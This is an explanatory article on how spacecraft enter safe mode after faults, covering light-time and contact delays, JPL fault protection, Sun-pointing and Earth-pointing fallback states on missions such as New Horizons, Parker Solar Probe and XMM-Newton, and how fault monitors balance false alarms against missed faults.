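# Spacecraft Safe Modes: How Machines Beyond Real-Time Command Stop Themselves

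## Why a distant spacecraft has to stop itself

Safe mode is a reduced operating state that a spacecraft enters by itself after a fault (something on board has broken or malfunctioned). The spacecraft stops its normal work but stays powered and warm or cool enough to survive, and it can still receive commands. Engineers call entering this state safing. Most robotic spacecraft have some form of safe mode, from satellites a few hundred kilometres up to probes far beyond the planets. Nobody can visit them to make repairs, and instructions from the ground often arrive too late to help, so the spacecraft has to make the first response itself.

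### The parts and the terms

Safing involves only a few of a spacecraft's parts. Solar arrays turn sunlight into electricity, which runs the equipment and charges a battery for when the arrays are in shadow or point the wrong way. Missions that go far from the Sun usually carry radioisotope thermoelectric generators instead, which make electricity from the heat of decaying plutonium. Heaters keep propellant and electronics warm enough to work. The attitude control system uses small thrusters or spinning wheels to turn the spacecraft and hold its attitude, the direction in which it points. A high-gain antenna is a dish whose narrow beam carries a lot of data, but only while it points accurately at Earth. A low-gain antenna spreads its signal widely, so it is slow but works in many attitudes. One central computer usually interprets commands and collects telemetry, the measurements that the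 spacecraft sends home. According to NASA's online primer on spaceflight, the same computer typically runs the high-level fault protection and safing routines.

Trouble in one of these parts spreads to the others. A spacecraft that loses its attitude may turn its arrays away from the Sun; the battery drains, the heaters go off and the propellant freezes. Morgan points out in *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft* that the spacecraft can then no longer manoeuvre. It drifts out of alignment with Earth and cannot send or receive signals. A modest pointing error can end a mission without any other part breaking first.

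NASA's draft *Fault Management Handbook* (2012) defines a failure as the unacceptable performance of an intended function, and a fault as the physical or logical cause of that failure. If a valve sticks and a tank overfills with gas, the stuck valve is the fault and the loss of pressure control is the failure.

Fault protection is the onboard hardware and software, and the ground procedures, that detect and respond to faults. The phrase comes from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), the NASA centre in California that has run many of the agency's planetary missions. JPL's *Fault Protection* (1995), part of a NASA series of preferred reliability practices, gives the purpose as removing single-point failures or their effects and keeping the spacecraft intact under abnormal conditions. A single-point failure is one that can end the mission alone, because nothing else on board can do the failed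 part's job. To keep the design simple, JPL does not require onboard fault protection to guard against sabotage or operator mistakes, and usually not against errors in the spacecraft's own design. Fault protection still catches some design errors, since a temperature check will detect an overheating component whether the cause is a broken part or a flawed design.

Safe mode is the general-purpose response within fault protection, used when no more specific remedy will do. *Resolving the Difficulties Encountered by JPL Interplanetary Robotic Spacecraft in Flight* (Morgan, 2011) describes the usual JPL design. Safe mode switches off every device the spacecraft can do without, turns the spacecraft to an attitude that keeps temperatures safe, puts the hardware into a safe state and sets up a two-way radio link through a low-gain antenna. It also ends the running sequence, the stored list of timed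 instructions the spacecraft was working through. Morgan describes the resulting state as power-positive (the spacecraft generates more electricity than it uses), thermally stable, able to communicate, and in a known configuration. The known configuration helps the people on the ground, who may at first have no idea what happened.

### Light time

A radio signal travels at the speed of light, about 299,792 kilometres a second. One astronomical unit (AU), the average distance from the Earth to the Sun, is about 149.6 million kilometres. Dividing the distance by the speed gives 499 seconds, so the one-way light time to any spacecraft is

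light time in seconds ≈ 499 × distance in AU.

| Destination | Distance from Earth | One-way light time | Fastest question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 0.0026 AU | 1.3 seconds | 2.6 seconds |
| Mars, nearest | 0.37 AU | 3 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Mars, farthest | 2.7 AU | 22 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Jupiter, nearest | 4.2 AU | 35 minutes | 1 hour 10 minutes |
| Jupiter, farthest | 6.2 AU | 52 minutes | 1 hour 43 minutes |
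| Voyager 1, November 2026 | 173 AU | 24 hours | 48 hours |

The values for the Moon and Mars agree with NASA's *What Is a Light-Day?*. The Jupiter rows use the planet's average distance from the Sun, 5.2 AU, minus or plus the Earth's 1 AU. Jupiter's orbit is slightly elliptical, so the true extremes lie a couple of minutes outside this range.

Voyager 1, which NASA launched in 1977, is the extreme case. On 18 November 2026 it reached one light-day from Earth, a distance of about 25.9 billion kilometres, or roughly 173 times the distance between the Earth and the Sun (Boucher, 2026, *Voyager 1 reaches one light-day from Earth*). NASA could not confirm the crossing until the next day, because the spacecraft's signal took a day to reach Earth.

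The same lag delays news of a fault. Morgan gives the example of Cassini, JPL's Saturn orbiter, whose signals took well over an hour to reach Earth. If a valve failed to close after the spacecraft had topped up the pressure in its fuel tanks, the pressure could climb to a catastrophic level before the first abnormal reading reached Earth. However quickly engineers could react, the spacecraft could be lost before they knew about the problem.

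### The rest of the delay

Light time is often the smaller part of the problem, because operators do not listen to most spacecraft continuously. They communicate with a spacecraft during a contact pass, a scheduled period when a ground station points an antenna at it. For deep-space missions, the antennas belong to NASA's Deep Space Network, which has three sites around the globe and is shared by many missions. Morgan considers continuous watching impractical because network time and round-the-clock staffing are expensive.

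Human response time is therefore a sum of four terms:

response time = wait for the next pass + signal down + diagnosis and decision + signal up.

Diagnosis can take far longer than the rest of a recovery. Morgan describes engineers comparing hundreds of telemetry products with archived data and design documents to work out what went wrong. On 14 November 2026, Voyager 1's team found that the spacecraft had stopped sending science and engineering data, according to NASA's *Voyager 1 Engineers Analyze Data Issue, Ready to Confirm Light-day* (2026). Its carrier, the radio signal without data on it, still came through. Foust (2026), in *Light-day journey*, quotes the project manager, Suzanne Dodd, as saying, "It takes two days to diagnose anything," and two days allows only one exchange with the spacecraft. On 27 November NASA was still working on a diagnosis. Tangermann (2026), in *Voyager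 1 Communication Fails Right as It Hits a Full Light-Day*, reports NASA's reminder that a similar problem in November 2023 kept the spacecraft from normal science until June 2024. That interruption lasted about seven months, although a signal takes less than two days to travel to the spacecraft and back.

An invented case shows how the sum works out against a deadline. A Mars orbiter suffers a pointing fault that turns its solar arrays partly away from the Sun. It has 600 watt-hours of usable energy in its battery, and it now uses 100 watts more than it generates. The battery will be empty in 600 ÷ 100 = 6 hours. The next contact pass is 8 hours away, Mars is 20 light-minutes from Earth, and the team needs 2 hours to understand the telemetry and agree on a command. Help arrives after

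8 h + 20 min + 2 h + 20 min = 10 hours 40 minutes,

which is 4 hours 40 minutes after the orbiter has died. Even this is generous, because it assumes that the station still has its antenna on Mars when the team is ready to transmit. If the pass has ended, a second wait goes into the sum.

The 6 hours are what the NASA handbook calls the time to criticality, which is how long the effects of a failure take to spread until they irrevocably compromise one of the system's objectives. People on the ground can handle a fault if they can respond in less time than that. In the invented case, they could do so only if the next pass were less than 3 hours 20 minutes away.

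If the same orbiter, with the same invented numbers, circled the Earth, the light time would almost vanish, but help would still arrive after 10 hours, 4 hours too late. Gaps in contact, more than distance, make a spacecraft unreachable. A signal takes about two thousandths of a second to reach a satellite 700 kilometres overhead, but the satellite circles the planet in roughly 100 minutes and stays above any one station's horizon for a quarter of an hour at most. On many orbits it misses that station altogether. Some operators add coverage with more stations or relay satellites. *Space Systems Engineering*, a chapter of an online textbook from Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, nonetheless states that spacecraft, in orbit or between planets, usually cannot count on continuous real-time control. CloudSat, an Earth-orbiting satellite, had three separate safe mode responses and five for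 low voltage in Morgan's tally, where Cassini had one of each. Counting responses is a crude measure, and Cassini had far more protection of other kinds, but CloudSat's designers clearly did not expect ground controllers to catch every problem.

The invented orbiter also shows why safe mode has to be power-positive. To last 10 hours 40 minutes on 600 watt-hours, the orbiter must cut its net drain from 100 watts to about 56, which it might manage just by switching off its instruments. To last two weeks, it would have to cut the drain below 2 watts, which in practice means turning the arrays back towards the Sun and using no more power than they supply.

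### Who does what

Under JPL's 1995 practice, fault protection should put the spacecraft into a safe state in which it can receive commands, and hold it there for a reasonable period, "typically two weeks", except during critical events such as orbit insertion. JPL puts an automatic response on board only if a response from the ground is not feasible or practical, or if the fault needs action within two weeks of detection. The ground team handles all other faults. Two weeks is many times longer than the light time to any planet, and the margin is presumably there for missed passes, slow diagnosis and disagreement about what to do. On Cassini, Morgan writes, the ground team should have been able to recover the spacecraft and restart its sequence within that period.

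Whether the spacecraft or the ground acts first, people diagnose the fault and handle any return to normal operations. Once a fault response has ended an ordinary sequence, the spacecraft should not resume that sequence by itself. It has to detect that something is wrong, stop, and reach a state it can survive in, which requires little understanding of the fault. A system that does this is much easier to build and test than one that can diagnose its own faults.

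JPL came to this arrangement while preparing for long flights to the outer planets. Around 1970 its engineers had an experimental laboratory computer called STAR, for "self-testing and repairing", intended for missions of ten years or more. It relied on spare units and on hardware that managed its own repairs. The two Voyagers, launched in 1977, kept fault protection routines in the computer that handled their commands. Their attitude control computer also needed protection, and the notes to *Computers in Spaceflight*, a history of NASA's computing, cite a June 1975 internal proposal on the subject.

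JPL lists four programmes that had used its practice by 1995: Voyager, Galileo, Magellan and Cassini. The practice was not limited to the most distant missions, since Magellan orbited Venus, which is never more than about 15 light-minutes from Earth. Galileo went to Jupiter, where even the quickest exchange with Earth takes more than an hour. Morgan lists Galileo, Voyager and Cassini as missions on which the delay put recovery from faults at high risk.

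By the time of Cassini, spacecraft were handling much more of their own fault recovery. Morgan describes what happens if one of Cassini's three plutonium generators shorts out. When the voltage has stayed too low for a set time, the power system isolates all three generators, cuts off every non-essential device, brings the voltage back under control and turns the essential hardware back on, including the main computer. It also leaves a marker for each generator recording what happened. Once the computer is running, its own fault protection reads the markers, reconnects the generators that still work and starts the safe mode response. Power has to be restored first because safe mode is software that runs on the main computer. The whole sequence has to finish long before the first sign of trouble could reach Earth.

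Voyager 1 had its own episode in October 2026, when the Deep Space Network failed to detect its signal at two scheduled attempts, on 18 and 19 October. The signal was back on 20 October, before the team had sent any command to investigate. JPL's *NASA’s Voyager 1 Conserves Power, Resolves Brief Communications Pause* (2026) reports that one group of thrusters had gone offline and their backups had turned on, a swap the spacecraft's computers make automatically when they detect a problem. Much as it did in 1995, JPL explains there that fault protection puts the spacecraft into a stable configuration and pauses normal operations, "giving engineers time to diagnose the issue and take action." At the end of October, the engineers were still investigating why the signal had disappeared.

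## Choosing the state the spacecraft falls back to

A spacecraft in safe mode has to keep working, possibly for weeks, to stay powered, steady, at a safe temperature and able to receive commands. If it switched everything off, it would lose its heaters and receiver along with its instruments, and nobody could turn it on again.

New Horizons, the probe NASA launched towards Pluto in January 2006, shows how much a spacecraft may have to keep running in safe mode. In *The New Horizons Spacecraft*, Fountain, Kusnierkiewicz and colleagues (2007) expected its single plutonium generator to supply about 200 watts at Pluto. The probe needs least power while cruising, when most of its instruments and even its transmitter are off. On the long leg from Jupiter to Pluto it hibernates, and its spin keeps it steady without onboard attitude control. Safe mode needs as much power as a course correction, because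 the thrusters must be ready to turn the probe and heaters must warm the catalyst that breaks down their propellant.

The designer therefore has to pick an activity that the spacecraft can sustain with damaged equipment. The main decisions are which way the spacecraft should face and which sensors and computers it should rely on when any of them may have caused the problem.

### From fault to waiting

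The order of the steps varies by mission, but a solar-powered spacecraft usually begins by shedding load, or switching off everything it can spare. Some of this needs no software. On New Horizons, the power distribution unit cuts power to non-critical equipment if the supply, normally about 30 volts, falls below a nominal set point of 28.5 volts.

Deciding what to leave on takes more thought. When Parker Solar Probe, which NASA launched in 2018 to fly through the Sun's outer atmosphere, enters safe mode, it restarts most of its equipment and turns its instruments off. *Fault Management Peer Review Day 1* (Kubota, 2013), a set of slides from the spacecraft's design stage, lists the exceptions. The cooling pump keeps running because the solar arrays would overheat without it. The star trackers, cameras that work out the spacecraft's attitude from the positions of stars, usually stay on too,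 because a restart would erase their stored attitude data.

The spacecraft also ends its stored command sequence. Engineers wrote those commands for a healthy spacecraft, and the next one might turn it towards a target or fire an engine. On Parker Solar Probe, safe mode rules out course-correction burns, high-rate science transmissions and any turn except to the default attitude or to communicate with Earth. Control passes to a spare processor before most of the other steps, so that a possibly faulty computer does not issue the commands for those steps.

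XMM-Newton, an X-ray telescope that the European Space Agency (ESA) launched in 1999, has a new safe mode that first stops the spacecraft's rotation and then finds the Sun. De Marco, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *XMM-Newton Reaction Wheel-Based Attitude Safe Mode*, describe three Sun sensors, each with a field of view reaching 97 degrees to either side of its centre. Together they leave a blind spot at the back of the spacecraft. If no sensor detects the Sun, the spacecraft turns at fixed rates until one does. Searching would be pointless during an eclipse, when the Earth hides the Sun, so onboard timers mark the expected eclipses. If all three sensors are dark while a timer is running, the spacecraft holds still.

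Once it has found the Sun, the spacecraft turns to its safe attitude and sets up a radio link, usually through a low-gain antenna. The radio itself may have failed, so when Parker Solar Probe has received no commands for too long, it restarts its radios and tries preset pairings of radio and antenna. It also switches to another processor and to the other side of its duplicated electronics. Then it rotates about the line to the Sun and tries the pairings again, in case Earth was outside every antenna's beam.

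The spacecraft then waits, but it must keep correcting its attitude. XMM-Newton can also turn about the Sun line at 10 degrees an hour to balance the momentum stored in its wheels until the ground team takes over.

### The Sun-pointing rule

Let **p** be the direction in which the solar panels face and **s** the direction from the spacecraft to the Sun. Both are vectors of length one, measured along the spacecraft's own axes. The shortest turn that brings the panels to face the Sun is

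turn axis = (**p** × **s**) / |**p** × **s**|

turn angle = arccos(**p** · **s**).

The cross product **p** × **s** is perpendicular to both directions, so a rotation about it can take **p** directly to **s**. The dot product **p** · **s** is the cosine of the angle between them. If the panels face along the z-axis, (0, 0, 1), and the Sun lies along the x-axis, (1, 0, 0), the cross product is (0, 1, 0) and the dot product is 0, so the spacecraft has to turn 90 degrees about its y-axis.

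Schaub (2018), in *Sun Pointing Using a Body-Relative Sun Direction Vector and Rate Gyro Information*, gives this rule for Basilisk, spacecraft simulation software from the University of Colorado. (Schaub writes the cross product in the opposite order because the memorandum describes the pointing error, which the turn has to undo.) The formula gives no turn axis in a few cases, which the software has to handle separately. Without a usable Sun direction, the spacecraft makes a slow search turn. If the panels already face the Sun, the cross product is zero and no turn is necessary. It is also zero when the Sun is exactly behind the panels, and the software then picks any axis perpendicular to **p**.

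The rule does not fix the spacecraft's rotation about the line to the Sun. Power does not depend on that rotation, so Parker Solar Probe can use it to sweep its antennas across the sky. A spacecraft can follow the rule without knowing the time, its place in its orbit or the position of the Earth. It needs a Sun sensor, a way of measuring how fast it is turning, and something to turn it with.

How accurately does it have to point? A flat panel's output falls with the cosine of its angle to the Sun. In an invented example, a spacecraft has an array that produces 300 watts when it faces the Sun squarely, and in safe mode it uses 200 watts. At an off-Sun angle θ it breaks even if

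300 cos θ ≥ 200, so cos θ ≥ 2/3, so θ ≤ 48 degrees.

The same calculation gives very different answers when the assumptions change. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Situation | Requirement | Largest off-Sun angle |
|---|---|---|
| Normal work, 280 W load | cos θ ≥ 280/300 | 21° |
| Safe mode, 200 W load | cos θ ≥ 200/300 | 48° |
| Safe mode, plus 50 W to recharge the battery | cos θ ≥ 250/300 | 34° |
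| Safe mode, array aged to 250 W | cos θ ≥ 200/250 | 37° |
| Safe mode, one third of each orbit in shadow | (2/3) × 300 cos θ ≥ 200 | 0° |

Shedding 80 watts of load more than doubles the permissible error, which is a good reason to do it before turning. The last row shows that a design with a comfortable margin in constant sunlight has none if the spacecraft spends a third of its time in the Earth's shadow, even with a perfect battery.

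The battery also has to last through the turn. Suppose the Sun starts directly behind the panels and the invented spacecraft turns at 90 degrees an hour, the top rate in XMM-Newton's new safe mode. The panels would take 88 minutes to turn to within 48 degrees of facing the Sun, and a 200-watt load could draw about 290 watt-hours from the battery in that time.

Power alone does not require precise sensors. A pointing error of 5 degrees reduces the 300-watt array's output by about 1 watt, and XMM-Newton's software treats anything within 5 degrees on both axes as Sun-safe. Antennas and heat impose tighter limits on pointing.

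### New Horizons: Earth first, then the Sun

New Horizons has no solar panels, so facing the Sun brings it no power. Its difficulty is staying in radio contact with Earth. The low-gain antennas, the usual fallback, could reach Earth only out to about one astronomical unit, a distance the spacecraft passed within months of launch. Beyond that, it has a high-gain dish, which gives its full performance within 0.3 degrees of the centre of its beam, and a medium-gain antenna, which works up to 4 degrees off.

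Fountain and colleagues describe two safe states. The spacecraft normally enters Earth Acquisition, in which it spins with its dish pointed at Earth, receives commands at about 7.8 bits a second and sends data at 10. A 1,000-bit message takes 100 seconds to send at that rate, but it gives engineers data to begin a diagnosis.

To point at Earth, however, the spacecraft needs its ephemeris, a stored model from which it computes where the Earth is, and working star trackers to orient itself toward that position. A fault can corrupt the ephemeris or disable the trackers, so if the ground cannot make contact in Earth Acquisition, the spacecraft falls back to Sun Acquisition. It points the dish at the Sun, which it can find without knowing its own position, and sends a "red" beacon, a plain radio tone meaning that a critical fault has occurred. This state is the last resort because the tone carries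 far less information than telemetry.

The Sun is a good target for an antenna in the outer solar system because Earth always appears close to it. From d astronomical units away, the angle between the two is never larger than the angle whose sine is 1/d. Near Jupiter that limit is about 11 degrees, which can put Earth well outside the medium-gain beam. It falls to 4 degrees at 14 astronomical units, and was less than 2 degrees at New Horizons' encounter with Pluto.

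### Parker Solar Probe: almost no room for error

Parker Solar Probe has to keep its heat shield between itself and the Sun. The 2013 design took it to 9.86 solar radii from the Sun's centre, where sunlight is 475 times as strong as at Earth. Only the shield, parts of the solar arrays and a few sensors and instruments could face that light. The spacecraft could tilt by about 2.2 degrees before sunlight reached equipment that had to stay in shadow, compared with the 48 degrees that the array in the invented example could tolerate.

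The ground could not respond quickly enough to help. Kubota expected three contacts a week during a solar encounter, with some communication gaps lasting up to 34 days, and put the required response times at seconds to minutes.

Kubota (2013), in *Fault Management Peer Review Day 2*, reports simulations of how long the spacecraft would take to tilt past its limit if attitude control stopped, as it might when a computer reset. The simulations used a preliminary design of the spacecraft and a slightly closer approach of 9.5 solar radii.

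| Condition when control stops | Time until sunlight passes the shield's protection |
|---|---|
| Correct pointing, little stored momentum | 30 to more than 800 seconds |
| Correct pointing, wheels near their momentum limit | 30 to 50 seconds |
| Already tilted to the point where sensors first detect the Sun, wheels near their limit | 15 to 27 seconds |
| Same tilt, already turning faster than about 0.1 to 0.14 degrees a second | under 5 seconds |

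The team allowed less than 5 seconds to restore control, which covers every row except the last. Further simulations restored control after exactly 5 seconds. With the wheels near their maximum momentum, the spacecraft recovered every time. With high initial turning rates, it went past the limit in 65 per cent of cases, all those in which it was still turning faster than 0.06 degrees a second when control returned. That percentage depends on the conditions the engineers chose to simulate, so it doesn't estimate the risk in flight. The simulations do show that a fast response could not save the spacecraft from every fault, and the slides stress the need to prevent unplanned turns.

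The spacecraft's last line of defence is a set of four solar limb sensors, mounted around its far end so that sunlight reaches them before any other part of the body. When the spacecraft is pointed correctly near the Sun, the sensors are dark. If sunlight hits one, the control software ignores the star trackers, the clock and the ephemeris, and turns the spacecraft until all four are dark again. This rule is even simpler than ordinary Sun-pointing and needs no estimate of the spacecraft's position.

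The solar arrays are harder to make safe. Near the Sun, the spacecraft folds them back until only their tips are in sunlight and pumps water through them to carry off the heat. By Kubota's figures, extending one wing by a single degree adds 1,315 watts of heat, a fifth of the cooling system's capacity. If the wings are pulled in too far, they supply too little power, and the water may eventually freeze. Within 0.35 astronomical units of the Sun, no fixed wing angle keeps the cooling system within its limits if the spacecraft's pointing can drift as far as the edge of the shadow, so the spacecraft has no steady safe state for power and temperature faults there.

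The designers settled for a temporary safe state. The spacecraft switches to another processor and its other set of electronics, reduces its electrical load and turns the solar arrays to an angle where they absorb little heat. A 2013 estimate put the time between the first sign of the fault and the command to move the arrays at about 5.4 seconds, within a limit of 10. The spacecraft then returns to normal automatic control of the arrays without asking the ground. Under the provisional limits, it could do so after 90 seconds if the arrays had cooled below 125°C, and otherwise 280 seconds after they reached the safe angle. Staying in the safe state longer would drain the battery or freeze the cooling system.

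*Integrating Reliability Engineering with Fault Management to Create Resilient Space Systems* (Jones, Fretz and colleagues, 2019) describes the design that flew, which has three safe modes. Seven of the nine critical faults concern power, temperature or attitude, and they lead to the solar array mode just described. Another fault, a computer system that keeps switching between processors, leads to a standby mode. The last is the expiry of the command-loss timer, which runs out after commands from Earth have stopped arriving, and it leads to the mode that searches for a radio link. Each mode deals with the threat most likely to destroy the spacecraft first. Nobody could find a single safe state that would work for every fault in this environment.

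### How simple should the safe state be?

Engineers have traditionally built safe mode from the fewest sensors and the least software that will do the job, and kept it separate from the equipment used in normal flight. With fewer parts, there is less to break and less to test. Separation matters at least as much, because a safe mode that shares a sensor or a program with normal operations may be affected by the same fault that interrupted them.

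ESA's *Safeguarding Safe Mode with Star Trackers* (2023) describes a study, led by the manufacturer Airbus Defence and Space, of a general-purpose safe mode built around star trackers, and argues for this approach. Nearly every mission already carries star trackers, and they work in many kinds of orbit, so engineers could reuse one basic design instead of building a new safe mode for each spacecraft. Star trackers also run throughout a mission, whereas sensors reserved for safe mode may run for only a few hours. According to ESA, the latest trackers give either a valid attitude or none at all.

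The team tested three models of star tracker under fast rotation and heavy radiation together, and found them very robust. It then checked the safe mode design against demanding cases from two planned missions, the space telescope Ariel and the Venus orbiter EnVision. The work ended in 2022 at technology readiness level 4, on a scale where 9 means proven in flight. Jena-Optronik, one of the partners, makes one of the three models tested.

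Parker Solar Probe's design supports both sides. Its limb sensors are the kind of rarely used equipment that worries ESA. Kubota notes that engineers cannot check that they work before a critical fault occurs, and therefore keeps duplicate signals available from each sensor. But the spacecraft relies on them because its star trackers can fail. Energetic particles from a solar eruption can white out a tracker's images, leaving only the gyroscopes, which measure rotation, to estimate attitude. Losing a tracker's reading is safer than using a wrong one, but the spacecraft still needs another way to find the Sun.

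ESA sees blurring the line between safe and normal operations as progress because it makes recovery quicker and behaviour more predictable. The benefit is plausible for a mission such as EnVision, which may have to enter safe mode in a low orbit around Venus or while dipping into the planet's atmosphere. The argument for dropping the simple Sun-seeking mode is much weaker. New Horizons uses its star trackers for the better safe state and keeps a cruder one in case they fail, which seems sounder for any mission that can support both.

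XMM-Newton came to a similar arrangement from the opposite direction, by adding a complicated safe mode to a simple one. In its original safe mode, dedicated electronics take the attitude control computer out of the loop and fire thrusters to face the Sun. This uses propellant, which the operators now expect to last until after 2034 and hope to outlive. The new mode uses reaction wheels, heavy electrically driven wheels that turn the spacecraft one way by changing their spin the other way. It exploits the conservation of angular momentum:

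final wheel momentum = initial wheel momentum + initial spacecraft momentum − desired spacecraft momentum.

The software measures the two initial terms, chooses the rotation that brings the Sun towards the centre of its sensors, and commands the wheels to absorb the difference. Wheels can only store momentum, so a spacecraft without thrusters has to keep the total within limits. Each of XMM-Newton's four wheels can store 40 newton-metre-seconds, and the engineers tested recoveries with totals of up to 27 newton-metre-seconds.

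De Marco and colleagues put the new software on the spacecraft's central computer to keep it independent of the attitude control computer. It is only partly independent, because commands to the wheels still pass through an attitude control computer. The procedure therefore starts by turning off the main attitude control computer and turning on its backup. If the wheels or the spacecraft do not respond as expected after four retries, the procedure tries again with different hardware. The older mode bypasses the attitude control computers. Using the central computer has another weakness, because earlier software patches there are lost if the processor halts, loses power or switches to its backup. The new safe mode is also a patch, so it would presumably be lost too.

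The extra capability took four patches and more than a year of work. The team prototyped the control software and tested it on a simulator, and a contractor then rewrote it for the spacecraft. In one simulated test, a wheel shut down with the telescope about 20 degrees off the Sun on two axes, and the new mode turned the telescope to face the Sun in about 35 minutes. In late February 2025 the operators tested the mode in flight, with all four wheels and with three, starting about 16 degrees off the Sun on each axis in four different directions. They started each recovery by command because causing a real attitude fault would have been too risky, so the flight test did not cover the automatic switch into the new mode after a detected fault, which the team had tested only on the simulator.

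The operators have kept the thruster mode. They plan to use the wheels for some recoveries to save propellant, but not to rely on them entirely until the thrusters show the first sign of failing.

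## Deciding when the fallback should trigger

Safe mode can trigger too late to save a spacecraft, or trigger needlessly and lose days of work. Hogan (2009), in *Effective Fault Management Guidelines*, an Aerospace Corporation handbook for US space programmes, attributes both errors to the limits designers set. A limit that is too wide can let a fault destroy hardware or leave the spacecraft unrecoverable, while one that is too tight makes the spacecraft swap out healthy equipment or stop work unnecessarily.

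### From a measurement to a response

A monitor is an onboard check that compares a measurement with a limit. In the JPL design that Morgan describes, the monitor counts how many readings in a row break the limit and requests a response when the count passes a set number, called its persistence. Persistence filters out brief disturbances and the odd readings that some equipment gives just after it comes on. A longer count on a general monitor also gives a more specific one time to find the fault first. Operators can turn individual monitors and responses on or off, which is convenient but carries risks.

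JPL's designers assume that faults come one at a time, so they treat any further alarms as symptoms of the first fault until the response to it has finished. Almost every response disables itself after its last step, so a false alarm cannot keep the spacecraft reconfiguring itself forever.

New Horizons launched with 126 of these checks, which its designers call rules, and had room for 512. Fountain and colleagues explain that a rule is a logical expression that can use any telemetry value on board. When the expression has been true a required number of times within a set interval, the rule runs one or more macros, which are stored lists of commands. The 132 macros on board at launch could power units on or off, change the spacecraft's mode, enable or disable rules, and run other macros. The team expected to keep revising the set during the flight.

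When a rule on New Horizons triggers, the spacecraft can correct the fault, send a radio tone to alert operators, or, if the fault is critical, run one of two "go safe" chains of commands. One chain ends in the Earth-pointing safe state and the other in the Sun-pointing safe state. Each rule triggers only after its condition has lasted for a time set for that rule, long enough that noisy data or the disturbance from a commanded turn won't trigger it.

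Some rules combine several measurements. To detect propellant leaks, the software calculates the volume of the gas in the tank, which by the ideal gas law is proportional to its temperature divided by its pressure, and compares it with a stored baseline. Suppose the gas starts at 20 bar and 293 kelvin. If it cools to 283 kelvin without a leak, the pressure falls to 19.3 bar, which would set off a simple alarm at 19.5 bar. The calculated volume stays the same, so the rule does not trigger. If the pressure instead falls to 18.5 bar at 283 kelvin, the gas has expanded by about 4 per cent, which means that propellant has left the tank.

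Another rule covers a mistake by the operators. New Horizons runs its command sequences from two memory segments in turn. If nobody has loaded a suitable sequence into the second one, the rule sends the probe to its Earth-pointing safe state, even if all its equipment is working, because it is about to run out of instructions.

### Trying smaller remedies first

Most spacecraft try smaller fixes before entering safe mode. They may retry a failed command, then reset the unit, then swap it for a spare, and stop normal work only if all of that fails. *Expect the best, plan for the worst* (Sintes Arroyo, Gison and O'Connell, 2025) describes this pattern on ESA's Sentinel-1 radar satellites. Their responses begin with a recovery that leaves the equipment running, go on to a complete unit swap, and end with a restart of the central software, which takes the satellite into a safe mode.

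A reset is worth trying because radiation can flip a bit in a healthy unit's memory and make it look broken. Hogan says designers usually limit the number of resets. Swapping to a spare is harder to get right, because the monitor may not show which part has failed. A Sun sensor that produces zero volts looks the same as a working sensor with broken input electronics. If the response replaces only the sensor, the fault may remain, so Hogan wants the response to take every suspect part out of use, including the data path.

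All these attempts take time. Suppose that a gyroscope fails and the monitor needs 3 seconds to confirm the problem, both at the start and after each remedy. A retry takes 2 seconds, a reset 30 and a swap 60. (These numbers are invented.) If nothing works, the spacecraft enters safe mode after

3 + (2 + 3) + (30 + 3) + (60 + 3) = 104 seconds.

If the spacecraft will turn dangerously far from the Sun in 80 seconds, the designer has to leave out a step. Without the reset, the total time falls to 71 seconds. The general monitor for attitude errors, which triggers a more drastic response, also has to wait long enough for the gyroscope's own remedies to work.

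### False alarms and missed faults

How much persistence is enough? Suppose that a monitor reads a sensor once a second, and that one reading in 1,000 is false. (All the numbers in this example are invented too.) There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so a monitor that acts on a single reading trips falsely about 86 times a day. If it needs three bad readings in a row, and the errors are independent, the chance that any particular three are all false is

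(1/1,000)³ = 1 in 1,000,000,000.

A billion seconds is about 32 years. In exchange, the monitor takes two seconds longer to respond to a real fault. But a spacecraft has many monitors, and 100 like this one would produce a false trip about every 10 million seconds, or roughly every four months.

| Bad readings needed in a row | False trips, one monitor | False trips, 100 monitors | Added delay for a steady fault | Average time to catch a fault that shows in half the readings |
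|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 a day | one every 10 seconds | none | 2 seconds |
| 2 | one every 12 days | one every 2.8 hours | 1 second | 6 seconds |
| 3 | one every 32 years | one every 4 months | 2 seconds | 14 seconds |
| 4 | one every 32,000 years | one every 320 years | 3 seconds | 30 seconds |
| 10 | practically never | practically never | 9 seconds | 34 minutes |

Requiring a fourth consecutive bad reading makes false trips a thousand times rarer and delays the response to a steady fault by only one second. An intermittent fault, such as a loose connection might cause, can take much longer to detect because every good reading resets the count to zero. If ten bad readings in a row were required, a monitor would take 34 minutes on average to detect a fault that appears half the time.

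A rule like New Horizons' reduces this problem because it counts bad readings within an interval. If the invented monitor needs three bad readings out of any five, it has a 50 per cent chance of catching the intermittent fault within the first five seconds, compared with 25 per cent if it needs three in a row. A single monitor's false trips also become more frequent, from one every 32 years to about one every five years.

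The right setting also depends on how fast the fault does harm. A monitor can wait through hundreds of readings while a large tank slowly cools. Parker Solar Probe's attitude control had less than 5 seconds to recover near the Sun, so its monitors could not wait that long. Hogan describes two ways to choose these settings. Engineers can list the ways each part might fail and build monitors to detect those failures, or they can start from the disasters they fear and work back to the signs that would precede them. The settings will need changing as parts age, so operators must be able to adjust both the limit and the persistence in flight.

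### Dust that looked like stars

The calculation multiplies three probabilities, which is valid only if one false reading does not make the next more likely. Suppose that one reading in 1,000 is still false overall, but each false reading has a 90 per cent chance of being followed by another. False readings would then come in runs averaging ten. About 8.6 runs would begin each day, and 81 per cent of them would last at least three readings. A monitor that needs three in a row would trip falsely seven times a day instead of once in 32 years.

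ESA's Rosetta probe faced a similar situation at comet 67P/Churyumov–Gerasimenko. On 28 March 2015 it passed about 14 kilometres above the surface, through gas and dust released by the comet as it approached the Sun. Dust grains near the comet can look like stars to a star tracker, and ESA reported that Rosetta's had registered hundreds of "false stars". According to *Rosetta mission status* (Martin, Taylor and colleagues, 2015), tracking problems began 50 kilometres from the comet, and tracking failed completely at 23 kilometres. It resumed about 24 hours later, when Rosetta was 75 kilometres away on its outward path.

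In the meantime, the spacecraft estimated its attitude from its gyroscopes, whose small errors add up over time. The high-gain antenna drifted off Earth, and the signal at the ground stations dropped sharply. When the trackers recovered, the spacecraft corrected its pointing at once, but the trackers kept identifying dust as stars. An onboard check found a mismatch between the trackers and the gyroscopes, and the spacecraft reconfigured some of its equipment. During the recovery the same check tripped again, and this time Rosetta entered safe mode.

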